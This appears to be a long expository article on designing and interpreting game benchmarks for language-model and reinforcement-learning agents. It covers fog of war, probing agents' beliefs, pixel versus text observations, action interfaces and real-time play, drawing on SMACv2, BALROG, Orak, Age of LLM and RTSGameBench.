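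In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that received only the current time step and their own identity number. Because these agents could not see allies or enemies, they could learn only what to do at each time step.

Agents that could see only the clock did as well on several maps as agents with normal sight. On others, such as one where 27 marines face 30, they did clearly worse but still won often. On all but four maps, at least one of the two training algorithms produced a good clock-only policy. A memorised sequence of orders kept working because SMAC's battles started with the same units in the same places every time and the computer opponent was predictable enough.

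Ellis and colleagues made three changes in the new version. The game draws the unit types at random before each battle. It also varies the starting positions, either scattering the two armies on opposite sides or surrounding the agents' army. Each unit type has its own sight range, and nearly its own attack range, instead of one fixed value for all. The researchers then repeated the clock-only test, which is the right way to confirm a repair and something few benchmark builders do. The clock-only agents failed to learn a good policy on any of the new maps, including maps where agents with sight had high win rates.

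Randomness forces an agent to look at the battle, but the information hidden from it may still be unimportant. In SMAC, units see further than they can shoot and the armies start close together, so a unit can usually see what it needs to. Ellis and colleagues therefore added an optional challenge in which the first unit to spot an enemy can always see it when it is in range, but each teammate has only a probability $p$ of ever being able to see it. Agents came close to solving some maps with $p=1$ but struggled to reach even modest win rates with $p=0$. Since the maps and armies were the same, this is good evidence that the hidden enemies mattered.

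The game normally gives each agent a list of the actions open to it, which includes attacks only on enemies within range. With this list in place, there was little difference between $p=1$ and $p=0$. An agent could use the list to find out which enemies it could attack, or just favour attacking and let the list rule out the impossible targets. The hidden information made a clear difference only after Ellis and colleagues removed the list.

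In a later audit, Tessera and colleagues used SMAX, which imitates these battles outside StarCraft, and found that memory helped on all nine original-style maps and all three new-style maps they tried. This seems to conflict with the clock-only result, since an agent that can win by seeing only the clock should have little to remember. Memory may have helped because it lets a network count turns. Knowing the turn number is useful on a map where every battle starts the same way, and an agent with neither memory nor a clock does not know it. A designer can rule out this explanation by giving the turn number to both agents in the memory check.

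Agents that train together can succeed without observing anything, even a clock. An earlier paper, *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025), describes a game in which four agents earn reward by predicting one another's actions. Agents with observations and memory scored 9.97. Blind agents, which received no observations, still scored about 9 because the four had settled into predictable habits during training. Replacing two of the four with scripted players lowered the score of every kind of agent to between 4 and 5. The researchers then trained new agents alongside scripted players that repeat a cycle of actions from a random starting point. The agents with memory learned to predict the cycle, the memoryless ones did worse, and the blind ones failed. The same learning method led agents to rely on shared habits or to use observations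 and memory, depending on what the game required.

Someone testing a commercial language model can't practically train a clock-only agent, but they can easily record the actions from a game the model won and replay them in new games without looking at the board. In the two-lane game, the replayed actions would win half the time. If they win nearly as often as the model does, the game does little to test how the model handles the fog.

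### Asking the agent what it cannot see

A win rate reflects both what an agent knows and how well it acts on that knowledge. The direct way to separate the two is to ask the agent what it knows. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents Task2Quiz, a test in which language models explore text games made of rooms, containers and locked doors. The models first carry out tasks that take them through most of the game world, then answer questions about where things are, how the rooms connect, which key fits which lock, and whether a given box is locked. The software generates the questions and correct answers from the game's records, so no human or second model has to grade the responses. The test has 30 game worlds, 224 tasks and 1,967 questions.

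These are the results for the models without any added memory system:

| Model | Tasks completed | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 69% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64% | 54% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61% | 52% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34% | 59% |

The model that completed the fewest tasks did best on the quiz. Liu and colleagues conclude that task success is a poor guide to what an agent understands. They also found that GLM-4.6 completed every task in the easy worlds but far fewer in the hard ones, while its quiz score stayed fairly stable.

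Qwen3 may have led because it understood more of its surroundings, or because it saw less of them and was readier to say it couldn't know an answer. To avoid unfairly testing a model on, say, a kitchen it never entered, the software checks whether the model's actions could have revealed each answer. If they could not, the correct answer becomes "not answerable", and the question still counts towards the score. A model that explores less therefore faces more of these questions. An agent that stayed in the first room and said "I can't know" to nearly everything would score close to 100%. Separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions would show which explanation is right for Qwen3.

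The same rule affects how to interpret scores in the models' weakest category, questions about properties such as whether a box is locked. The models in the table scored 28% to 44% on these. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lack of exploration, because a model has to try the lid to find out. But a model that never tried the lid could still have earned the point by saying that it didn't know, so at least some of the lost points probably come from guessing.

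When fog hides part of the game, even a perfect reasoner is often wrong about the facts, so the answer key should contain the probabilities that the evidence supports. After reports of left, left and right in the two-lane game, the correct answer is "left, with probability 0.8", even if the attacker turns out to be on the right. An agent that said "definitely right" in that case was lucky. In a small game, the designer can compute the correct belief with Bayes' rule and compare the agent's answer with it. In a larger game, the designer can collect many answers and check whether the things an agent calls 80% likely are true about 80% of the time.

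It is also better to ask the questions in a copy of the conversation and then discard the copy. Otherwise, writing down where the enemy might be could help the model play better on its next turn.

### Illegal actions as a sign of belief

Some benchmarks try to infer an agent's beliefs from its mistakes. In *Age of LLM*, Ricci (2026) had 15 language models play 54 one-on-one matches of a strategy game on a small grid under fog of war. Players build mines, scout with drones, and win mostly by destroying the enemy base with tanks or a nuclear bomb. A model can order up to three actions per turn, and the game discards any that are illegal. In the June 2026 results, 295 of 5,258 actions (5.6%) were illegal.

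| Reason for rejection | Actions |
|---|---|
| Cell not in the player's field of view | 101 |
| Unit not found, or not the player's own | 55 |
| No valid enemy target at the cell | 14 |
| Everything else, such as moving too far | 125 |

The first three rows account for about 58% of the illegal actions. Ricci classifies these as errors caused by fog or by losing track of the state, and so treats the illegal-action rate as a measure of how well a model keeps an accurate belief about the hidden board.

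That reading seems too generous. The game carries out a turn's actions one by one, and according to Ricci's prompt, if a scout moves away first, a later order to build on the cell it was watching will fail. The model may know what is on that cell but have given its orders in the wrong sequence. "Unit not found" is also ambiguous, because a newly built unit can move on the turn it appears, but the model has not yet received its identifier and apparently has to guess it. Only the 14 attacks on missing targets look like clear cases of a wrong belief about the enemy, and some of those could be attacks with the wrong type of unit.

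The measure also misses most wrong beliefs. A model that sends its tanks to guard the wrong side against an attack makes only legal moves. Gemini Pro 3.1 had the lowest rate of illegal actions (1.1%) and won two of its five matches, while GPT-5.5 had a rate of 5.6% and won all seven of its matches. Across the 15 models, those with more illegal actions tended to score lower, but the correlation was weak (−0.35) and could easily be due to chance.

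The Chinese chess experiment gives another reason for caution. In the restricted games that models failed to win, rejected moves made up 33% of the models' actions. Chai and colleagues found that the share was already 29% in the first quarter of these games, whereas it should have started low and risen if the models were gradually losing track of the board. They take this to mean that models lose track early, but it could also mean that models struggle to produce legal moves once they no longer receive a list of them.

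Age of LLM requires less memory than its fog of war suggests. The game records the enemy buildings and resource deposits a player has discovered, along with the turn each was last seen, and supplies this record every turn. The model also receives the current view, the results of the previous turn and all messages between the players, but not its older observations. If an enemy tank drove out of sight five turns ago, the model has no record of it unless someone mentioned it in a message, so a mistake about that tank can't count as a failure of memory.

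The prompt gives the coordinates of both bases. A player must "discover" the enemy base before launching the bomb, but this only means sending a unit close to a known location. The version of the prompt used in these matches also advised models to scout early with a drone, so the early scouting in the results is partly due to that advice.

Ricci rightly presents the ranking as preliminary. Models played between 3 and 15 matches each, against different mixes of opponents, and did not systematically swap sides. GPT-5.5 won all seven of its matches, but the 95% confidence interval for its true win rate runs from about 0.59 to 1. For future work, Ricci suggests comparing each model's description of the board with the true state on every turn, which would test the models' beliefs much more directly than counting illegal actions.

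All 54 matches took place with the fog on. Turning it off would also change what players may do, because a player can build only on cells in view and can launch the bomb only after finding the enemy base. A change in the results could therefore come from the extra freedom to build and launch rather than from seeing more of the board. A fairer comparison would show both players the whole board but still limit building and launching as if the fog were on.

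## Choosing pixels, text or structured data

An agent's score can depend as much on the form of its observations as on which facts the fog of war hides, because the form determines how much work the agent must do to extract the facts. In *Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o scored 81.4 out of 100 in the farming game Stardew Valley when it played from a written description. It scored 0 when it played from screenshots, although the screen showed everything in the description.

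### One moment in three forms

Suppose each lane of the two-lane game now has six cells, numbered outward from the base, with fog over the far end. It is turn two, and the agent has five coins.

In the pixel version, the agent receives an image of 320 by 240 pixels. Two grey roads lead away from a castle. A red figure with a short green bar over its head stands on the left road, a blue figure stands at the near end of the right road, and dark cloud covers the far end of both roads. The turn number and the coins appear in a corner.

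As text, the same moment might look like this:

```json
{"turn": 2, "coins": 5,
 "defender": {"lane": "right", "cell": 1},
 "visible_enemies": [{"type": "raider", "lane": "left", "cell": 4, "health": 3}],
 "fog": {"left": [5, 6], "right": [4, 5, 6]}}
```

As structured data, it is fifteen numbers: one row for each lane, then the turn, the coins and the enemy's health.

```
[0, 0, 0, 2, 9, 9]
[1, 0, 0, 9, 9, 9]
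[2, 5, 3]
```

An agent working from the image has to notice that the red shape is a separate object, recognize it as an enemy, work out which cell it occupies and judge its health from the length of the bar. The JSON provides all of this directly. It also labels the enemy a raider, and a language model has learned a good deal about raiders from its training text. Careless labels can reveal even more, since a name like "raider_7" suggests that there are six others.

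Text is harder for a language model to use when there is a lot of it, since only one line may matter. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) estimate in *BALROG* that a record of one NetHack game can take more than 700,000 tokens, the word fragments a language model reads.

An array of numbers is compact, but it doesn't explain its own codes, such as 2 for a raider and 9 for fog. A reinforcement-learning agent learns the meanings through practice, while a language model needs a key in its prompt. NetHack's research version supplies such arrays, and BALROG uses separate software to turn them into sentences.

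The layout of the text matters too. *GlyphBench* (2026) took four of BALROG's games and replaced the original descriptions with a grid of symbols, in which each symbol's position shows where the object is. Across five models and four games, the average score rose in 12 of the 20 combinations, stayed the same in five and fell in three. The largest gain was in MiniHack, a set of small tasks built on NetHack, where OpenAI's Astra went from 65% to 85%. BALROG's text for MiniHack already includes a character map, so the gain probably came more from the layout than from new information. Reports of a gap between text and images therefore need to specify how the text was laid out.

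### What makes a comparison fair

A comparison between pixels, text and structured data is fair only if they carry the same information. If the JSON gives the raider's health and the screenshot has no health bar, the text agent has information the image agent can't get, and the gap between their scores reflects that difference as well as the difference in format. The designer can check for this by asking several people to fill in the JSON from the screenshot, and must then remove any field they can't fill in or add that information to the picture. Pictures also often show things the description leaves out, such as the edge of the board. Both agents need the same history too, because an agent given ten past descriptions has more information than an agent given one frame.

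When text and images carry the same information, text alone tests how well the agent plays after other software has described the game state, while an image alone tests perception and play together. Adding an image to a complete text description tests only whether the image helps, not whether the agent can interpret it, because the agent could ignore the image and lose no information.

If the picture makes things worse, two controls help to explain why. One pairs the text with a blank image, and the other pairs it with an image from a different moment of the game. Here are invented win rates for two agents:

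| Observation | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 70% | 70% |
| Image alone | 30% | 30% |
| Text and matching image | 62% | 62% |
| Text and blank image | 62% | 70% |
| Text and image of another moment | 61% | 45% |

The two agents differ only in the last two rows. Agent A's score drops as much with a blank image as with a real one, so the picture's content is not the cause. Agent A may handle any prompt with an image less well. Agent B's score doesn't drop with a blank image but falls sharply when the picture contradicts the text, so Agent B does rely on pictures. It probably loses the 8 points with matching pictures by misreading some of them.

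A further test separates misreading from poor play. The designer asks the model to write the JSON from the screenshot, then has it play from its own JSON. If agent B wins 70% of games from the correct text, 40% from its own JSON and 30% from screenshots, misreading accounts for the 30-point drop from 70% to 40%. The remaining 10 points come from having to choose a move directly from a screenshot.

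*Do You See Me* (2025) applies a similar idea to visual puzzles by pairing a reasoning problem with a plain question about the picture. In one example, the model miscounts dots when answering the plain question, then repeats the mistake in the reasoning problem, where its reasoning is otherwise correct.

### Adding pictures in BALROG

BALROG dates from November 2024 and combines six existing games:

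- BabyAI, in which the agent follows instructions such as "go to the blue ball" in a small grid world
- Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft
- TextWorld, a text adventure
- Baba Is AI, in which the player changes the rules of a puzzle by pushing word blocks around
- MiniHack
- NetHack itself

The software generates new levels, so a model is unlikely to have met the same one before.

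Paglieri and colleagues tested models first with a text description, then with the same description plus a picture of the current moment. This tested whether adding a picture helps, but without an image-only condition it could not show whether a model can play from pictures alone. To limit computation, they supplied one picture at a time and gave the history as text.

The published text average covers all six games, but the average with images covers only five, because TextWorld has no pictures. To compare the two on the same games, the table adds a text average for those five, calculated from the published scores.

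| Model | Text, six games | Text, five games | Text and image, same five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.6% | 30.8% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4o | 32.3% | 30.9% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 27.3% | 30.5% | 21.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.0% | 25.2% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.4% | 18.4% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 16.8% | 18.9% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.6% | 17.6% | 14.9% |

In the published averages, Gemini 1.5 Pro's apparent gain of almost five points from pictures is nearly all due to an error in Google's interface. The interface wrongly flagged the TextWorld prompts as unsafe, so both Gemini models scored 0 in that game, which lowered only their text averages. When text and pictures are compared on the same five games, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score barely changes and Gemini 1.5 Flash does worse with pictures.

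Overall, five of the seven models did worse. GPT-4o and the two Llama models dropped by between 8 and 10 points, which is too much to be chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 4.7 points, but each of its averages has a standard error of about two points, so that gain is less certain.

Missing information can't explain the drops in Baba Is AI scores when a picture was added. The text left out the edges of the grid, so the picture could only have added information, yet GPT-4o's score fell from 34% to 19%. In NetHack, the picture replaced a character map, but this hardly affects the averages because every model scored below 2% with or without the picture.

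To test whether Crafter's unfamiliar artwork was the problem, Paglieri and colleagues redrew the game in three dimensions with Minecraft's graphics, which are common on the web. This did not help, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 37% to 25%. But a three-dimensional view also makes it harder to count grid cells, so the test changed more than the artwork. A blank-image condition would have shown whether the models were misreading the pictures or performing worse simply because the prompt contained an image.

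These models are now two years old. Paglieri and colleagues still maintain a leaderboard, which ranks models by the average share of the games they complete. *AutoMem* (2026), a July paper on memory, takes its comparison scores from this leaderboard, including those for Gemini 3.1 Pro Thinking and Claude Opus 4.5. But Epoch AI's *BALROG* page, which republishes the leaderboard's results, describes the observations as text, so a rise in the ranking is not evidence that models have become better at interpreting images. Text play has still improved greatly, from a best MiniHack score of 15% in 2024 to Astra's 65% with BALROG's own descriptions.

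### Text, screenshots or both in Orak

Orak covers 12 popular video games, including Street Fighter III, Super Mario, StarCraft II and the puzzle game 2048. Park and colleagues compared forms of observation in all except Minecraft, because their version of it could not show the game from the player's viewpoint.

They sorted the games by whether the screenshot contains everything in the text, which BALROG had not done. It does in five games, so they could fairly test text, image and both. In the other six, the text includes things that are off the screen, such as an inventory, so they tested only text and both.

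These are the averages for the five equivalent games, calculated from the published scores. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other models from early 2025.

| Model | Text alone | Image alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.8 | 15.7 | 42.1 |
| GPT-4o | 34.2 | 11.9 | 23.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30.2 | 15.5 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 16.8 | 14.6 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 7.9 | 5.7 | 5.9 |

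Every model did worst overall with screenshots alone. Much of the loss came from Stardew Valley, where no model scored above 8 from images, while the three commercial models scored between 54 and 81 from text. In Street Fighter III, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 16.7 from text, 23.3 from images and 33.3 from both. Park and colleagues suggest that the details of a fight are hard to put into words.

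The effect of adding an image to the text is much less certain. It appears to help Gemini 2.5 Pro and hurt Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but both results depend on Baba Is You. Gemini's average on that game rose from 73.3 to 86.7, and Claude's fell from 46.7 to 20. The averages and their spreads are consistent with three attempts per condition, with one attempt accounting for each change. Gemini's worst attempt would have scored 20 with text alone and 60 with the image added, and Claude would have solved the level once with text alone and never with the image added. Without Baba Is You, both models gain about two points from the image.

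The evidence that adding images hurts GPT-4o is stronger. Its score in Stardew Valley halved when it received both text and images, and its average across the six other games fell from 67.6 to 50.3. In the courtroom game Ace Attorney, it dropped from 85.3 to 53.5, with little variation between attempts. Across the same six games, Claude barely changed, scoring 60.6 with text and 59.5 with both, while Gemini fell from 75.4 to 69.9, mostly because of Slay the Spire, where scores were erratic. Orak therefore does not show that images help Gemini in general.

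For Orak, Park and colleagues collected about 11,000 examples of stronger models, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, playing its 12 games through text. They fine-tuned two small Llama 3.2 models on these examples and tested them on stages or characters absent from the training data.

| Game | Llama 1B before | Llama 1B after | Llama 3B before | Llama 3B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street Fighter III | 0 | 42.0 | 12.0 | 40.0 |
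| Darkest Dungeon | 0 | 93.4 | 87.2 | 92.0 |
| Slay the Spire | 0 | 8.0 | 0 | 10.7 |
| Baba Is You | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| StarCraft II | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training on a few thousand examples improved a billion-parameter model's results in Darkest Dungeon without making it an expert. Park and colleagues attribute the gains mostly to the models learning to produce valid actions. Darkest Dungeon seems fairly easy once a model can do that, since all the larger models scored above 80 without training. In the games that demand more reasoning, the small models improved little or not at all.

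Models trained on ten of the games improved slightly on the two they had not seen. In Super Mario, the 1B model rose from 18.7 to 26.7 and the 3B model from 31.8 to 34.4. In 2048, both rose from almost zero to about 3. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the 3B model rose from 0 to 8.4 on easy tasks and 12.6 on hard ones, but the 1B model got worse. A low text score can therefore mean that a model has never practised the format, and presumably a low image score can too.

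Orak's scores quickly became outdated. The company Quesma (2026) reports that by August 2026, at least five models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, could clear all eight opening levels of Baba Is You on every attempt. Models have also become better at playing by sight. In a June post about training models to play games from vision alone, the researcher Karten (2026) writes that Claude Fable 5 had beaten Pokémon FireRed and that such training had already worked on a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters.

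### How well models read a board

A model can also be tested on reading a game without playing it. *LLMs as Rules Oracles* (Peper, Gandra and colleagues, 2026) presents LudoBench, a set of 638 questions in three tiers about pictures of five board games, including Catan and Carcassonne. In Kingdomino, where players build a kingdom from tiles, an example from the lowest tier asks how many crowns are in the picture. The next tier requires applying the rules, for instance to work out the kingdom's score. The highest tier asks for the best move, such as which new tile would add the most points.

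| Tier | Average of nine models | Hobbyist players |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the board | 63% | 96.7% |
| Applying the rules | 36% | 89.1% |
| Finding the best move | 8% | 82.2% |

The models ranged from GPT-4o to Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, and the best reached about 76% in the lowest tier. In the other two tiers, the comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the models, because their averages include runs in which they received no rulebook, while the hobbyists could always consult one.

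Misreading the picture, rather than poor reasoning, could explain most of the fall from 63% to 8%. If a puzzle depended on five separate facts in the picture, and a model read each one correctly 63% of the time, it would read all five correctly in about 10% of puzzles. This is only an illustration, because the number five is invented and real errors tend to cluster. To settle the question, Peper and colleagues would need to test models with the board written out as text. They did vary the form of the rulebook, and found that models often did worse with images of its pages than with the plain text, although the images included all the diagrams.

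Newer models see much better, though not reliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt. When a model had to be right on every repeated attempt at all four versions of a question, those five averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

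Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with perception than with text. The 73% is a share of the errors, not of the pictures models saw, so it depends on how many questions involve pictures. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong.

The exam consists of separate questions, while a game requires the agent to read one screen after another. An agent that reads each screen correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, has only a 22% chance of reading 50 screens without a mistake. But many mistakes would do no harm, and the agent may notice a mistake when it reads the next screen.

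Current models often misread screenshots. *TuringSpace* (2026) tests them on interactive CAPTCHAs, puzzles like those websites use to keep out bots. Many require judging a three-dimensional scene from a flat screenshot. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts and Gemini 4 Argon failed 153. Misreading the screenshot caused 57.1% of the failures analysed, faulty reasoning caused 35.5%, and skipping an important frame or acting before it appeared caused the other 7.4%. No model failed because it clicked in the wrong place. Even where models could see the result of each action, misreading caused 85 of 129 failures.

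Other recent tests had similar results. In *StateSight* (2026), which has models reconstruct spatial arrangements from images, more errors came from misreading the images than from faulty reasoning. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found consistent weaknesses across 2,876 visual questions chosen to be easy for people.

### Whether failure on pixels counts against planning

There are good reasons to test agents on pixels alone, as GameWorld and VideoGameBench do. People play from the screen, and picking out what matters on it is part of playing well. In Orak's Super Mario, the text lists the position and size of each obstacle and enemy and leaves out the scenery, so that selection has already been made for the agent. Using screenshots also means that nobody has to write such a description for every game. The form of the description can matter a great deal. In GlyphBench's tests, replacing BALROG's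 descriptions with a grid of symbols raised one model's score in MiniHack by 20 points. Pixels also suit benchmarks meant to predict how an agent will cope with ordinary software, because much of that software offers only a screen.

The argument for text is that an agent working from pixels can plan soundly and still fail because it misreads the board, for example by sending its defender to the wrong lane after confusing left with right. Such errors are common enough to make a test misleading. TuringSpace includes tasks designed to test reasoning, in which the model has to mentally rotate, fold or cut an object. Misreading caused 35 of the 63 failures on these tasks, so a "reasoning" score would have reflected mostly errors in perception.

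Text also exposes failures unrelated to vision. In BALROG's version of NetHack, models often climbed the first staircase, which ends the game at once. Several of the same models correctly said this was fatal when asked in a separate conversation. In Orak's Super Mario, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the exact coordinates of every obstacle but covered only 38% of the course, while human novices working from the screen finished it.

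An agent that wins from screenshots must have seen and planned well enough for that game, provided the game needs planning, but one that loses may have failed at either. A benchmark meant to measure planning should therefore use the text version as its main test and report the screenshot results next to it. TowerMind makes this possible because it can present the same game as pixels, text or structured data.

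Sometimes an agent does better from the screenshot than from text, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in Street Fighter III, though with so few fights that may have been luck. If the result holds over more games, the designer should suspect that the text leaves out something a player needs, such as the opponent's stance just before a kick.

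## Setting the actions and the clock

After deciding what the agent sees, a designer still has to choose which orders the agent may give and whether the game waits for them. Both choices affect whether the game tests planning or tactical control, meaning the direction of individual units from moment to moment. This distinction doesn't arise in the two-lane game because a single order decides the outcome. Suppose instead that the agent commands twelve archers, and raiders keep arriving in both lanes for ten minutes. A sound plan might be to hold the left lane with eight archers and wall off the right. The work needed to carry out that plan depends on the interface.

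| Interface | What the agent writes | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Single-unit orders | "Archer 7, move to cell 3", "archer 7, shoot raider 2", and so on for all twelve | Carries out each order |
| Group orders | "Squad A, hold the left lane at cell 3" | Moves each archer and picks its targets |
| Scripted building and fighting | "Build a wall", "train an archer" | Chooses the site and runs every battle |

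If each archer gets one order every five seconds, controlling them individually takes 1,440 orders in ten minutes. Controlling them as two squads takes 240, and the scripted version takes perhaps a few dozen. With individual control, an agent with a good plan can still lose by mixing up two archers. The scripted version removes that risk, but also the chance to win by clever manoeuvring.

Automatic targeting and pathfinding have the same effect and are easier to overlook because they don't appear in the list of actions. If archers walk round walls and shoot the nearest raider without being ordered to, the game engine is handling some of the tactics, and this should be disclosed in a benchmark report.

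### Separating the plan from the control

To find out which ability limits an agent, a designer can keep the plan fixed and vary who directs the units, then keep the control fixed and vary the plan. These are invented win rates for one model:

| | Model directs the units | Script directs the units |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own plan | 20% | 70% |
| Expert's plan | 25% | 85% |

Handing the units to a script adds 50 percentage points, so this model's main weakness is control. The expert's plan adds 15 points when the script directs the units but only 5 when the model does, because the model lost most games in skirmishes before the plan could take effect. Testing both plans only under the model's control would therefore wrongly suggest that planning hardly matters in this game. The expert's plan also has to include rules for rebuilding, since a bare list of purchases stops working as soon as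 the opponent destroys something on it.

*LLM-PySC2* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2024) ran something close to the first half of this test in StarCraft II, with GPT-4o-mini playing full games against the built-in computer opponent. In the easy version, the model ordered buildings by name and told the army as a whole to attack, defend, retreat or scout. A second version kept ordering buildings by name but had the model direct each kind of unit, including its special skills. A third kept the whole-army commands but required map coordinates for every new building.

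| Version | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy control, easy building | 100% | 100% | 92% | 50% | 42% |
| Full unit control, easy building | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Easy control, full building | 75% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each cell covers 12 games. At level 3, the same model with the same building system went from eleven wins to none when it had to direct its own units, a drop far too large to be chance. Li and colleagues report that the models directing units often gave mistaken orders, and that the model placing buildings often chose dangerous or invalid sites.

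The comparison is imperfect because full unit control also split the army among several copies of the model. These copies had to coordinate by sending messages, so some of the losses may come from poor communication. The plan wasn't strictly fixed either, because a player who keeps losing battles can build less. Even so, the easy version shows that GPT-4o-mini could plan a StarCraft game well enough to beat a level 3 opponent, although the full-control results alone would probably have suggested that it couldn't.

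TextStarCraft II, a slightly older interface, is close to the easy version. The model chooses what to build and train, and scripts direct all the units. Li and colleagues report that language models won about half their games there against the level 5 opponent and almost none at level 6, which is similar to GPT-4o-mini's results in their own easy version. Such a score reflects how well the model manages an economy and how good the scripts are, but not how well the model fights.

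The benchmark in *From Winning to Understanding* (ICML 2026), built on the strategy game Red Alert, lies in between. The model issues a limited number of broad economic and tactical orders at a low frequency, and the software executes them deterministically. Every model therefore gets the same quality of execution, and only the plans differ. Six models played 30-minute matches, and none was best at everything. A model might run its economy well but coordinate its attacks badly, or follow human instructions such as "surround the enemy" precisely but struggle against an opponent that adapted.

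### Whether the game waits

A designer can pause the game until the agent answers, let it run for a fixed interval between decisions, or never pause it. Suppose a raider starts at cell 6 and moves one cell per second toward the base, and a model needs four seconds to reply. In real time, the model's order to shoot at cell 6 arrives when the raider is at cell 2. If the game pauses until the model replies, the raider is still at cell 6 when the order arrives. If the game pauses for a decision every three seconds, the model sees the raider at cells 6 and 3 before it reaches the base, so the model gets one chance to correct a mistake, but with a six-second interval it gets none.

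Designers first had to deal with agents that were too fast. DeepMind's AlphaStar initially read the whole visible map at once, without moving a camera as human players must, and human players complained that it won some battles through bursts of precise orders that no human could match. For the version that reached StarCraft II's Grandmaster league in 2019, DeepMind restricted the agent to a camera view and to 22 actions in any five seconds, or about 264 a minute, which is in the range of a professional player. This cap still allows all 22 actions within a single second, so human-like control requires a limit on bursts as well as on the average.

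Language models have the opposite problem of responding too slowly. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) had models play ten games, mostly from the 1990s, in real time from screenshots. By the time a model replied, the screen had often changed too much for its action to make sense. A Lite version therefore pauses three of the games until the model replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored 0.48% on the full benchmark and 1.6% on Lite.

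Pausing did not change the two models' scores on the three games that both versions share. In each version, both models reached only the first checkpoint in *Kirby's Dream Land*, which is worth 4.8% of that game. Their overall scores rose from 0.48% to 1.6% because the version without pausing averages over ten games and the version with pausing averages over three. GPT-4o did improve, since it reached the Kirby checkpoint only when the game paused.

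The checkpoints are far apart, so small improvements often don't change the score. When Zhang and colleagues scored progress by hand in finer steps, every model did considerably better with pausing. Each model played each game only once, though the researchers saw little variation when they repeated some of the runs. The paused scores were still very low, so slow replies can't have been the models' only difficulty. They also had trouble operating the controls. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro hit all ten targets in a practice game that required clicking. In another that required dragging a marker along a path, Claude completed one level of ten and Gemini none, although one of the researchers finished every level through the same interface. These scores are from spring 2025, and models have since become much better at playing from screenshots.

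Whether a game is turn-based or real-time can change which model wins. In *Beyond Scaling* (2026), models that reason at length led head-to-head contests when play was turn-based, but faster models beat them in real time. *ROAR* (2026) also puts agents under time pressure, in a multiplayer shooter that runs independently of them, so a slow agent falls behind.

A real-time score therefore measures a model together with the servers it runs on. The same model could do worse at a busy hour, or better a month later on new hardware. If speed matters for the intended use, as it would for a robot, this is fair to measure, but the published results need to include response times. A more repeatable method is to pause the game while the model answers, then advance it by a standard delay for each word the model wrote.

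Pausing the game lets an agent think for any length of time. The results then don't show whether a model spent two seconds or ten minutes on each decision, so paused benchmarks should cap or at least report the amount of reasoning.

Another way to avoid the delay is to have the model write a program that plays at full speed. Tong (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?*, tests this in 16 games and finds that even strong models struggle. The program can react instantly, but the model has to anticipate what the program should react to, which shifts the difficulty back towards planning.

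Reinforcement-learning agents remain strong at fast control. *AtariBench* (2026) tested models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 in 30-second runs of Atari games. Trained agents were publicly available for 16 of the games and ranked first in 14 of them. These agents had practised the same game they were tested on, so their lead reflects training as well as reaction speed.

### RTSGameBench

*RTSGameBench* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent attempt to remove the need for fast reflexes from a strategy game. It uses *Beyond All Reason*, an open-source war game with larger maps and armies than *StarCraft II*. The game's engine automates much of the detailed control. Units find their own routes and fire at enemies in range, builders work through a queue, and factories can repeat their orders. The agent decides what to build and where, what to produce, and where to send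 its forces on a 100-by-100 grid.

The game pauses while the agent decides, then runs for a fixed interval, one minute of game time in full matches. The agent therefore gets one scheduled decision per minute, while AlphaStar could take up to 264 actions in the same time. The agent receives a written description of the game state, a map, and up to four close-up views. Software chooses the close-ups, starting with the sites of recent fighting, so the agent doesn't have to decide where to look, whereas AlphaStar had to use actions to move its camera.

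Matches come in four types, each with three difficulty levels. The agent controls one player, and the game's built-in AI controls the rest, including the agent's allies. Model agents played 30 games per setting and people played 10, using the same interface. The table gives the best result by any model agent.

| Match | Model, levels 1 / 2 / 3 | Human, levels 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Duel | 100% / 43% / 30% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
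| Two against two | 83% / 40% / 20% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Three against four | 17% / 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% / 80% |
| Free-for-all, four players | 20% / 7% / 0% | 100% / 100% / 70% |

The human results show that the settings can be won through this interface, which is the main thing a benchmark needs from a human baseline. They also show that an agent's failure can't be blamed on being limited to one decision a minute.

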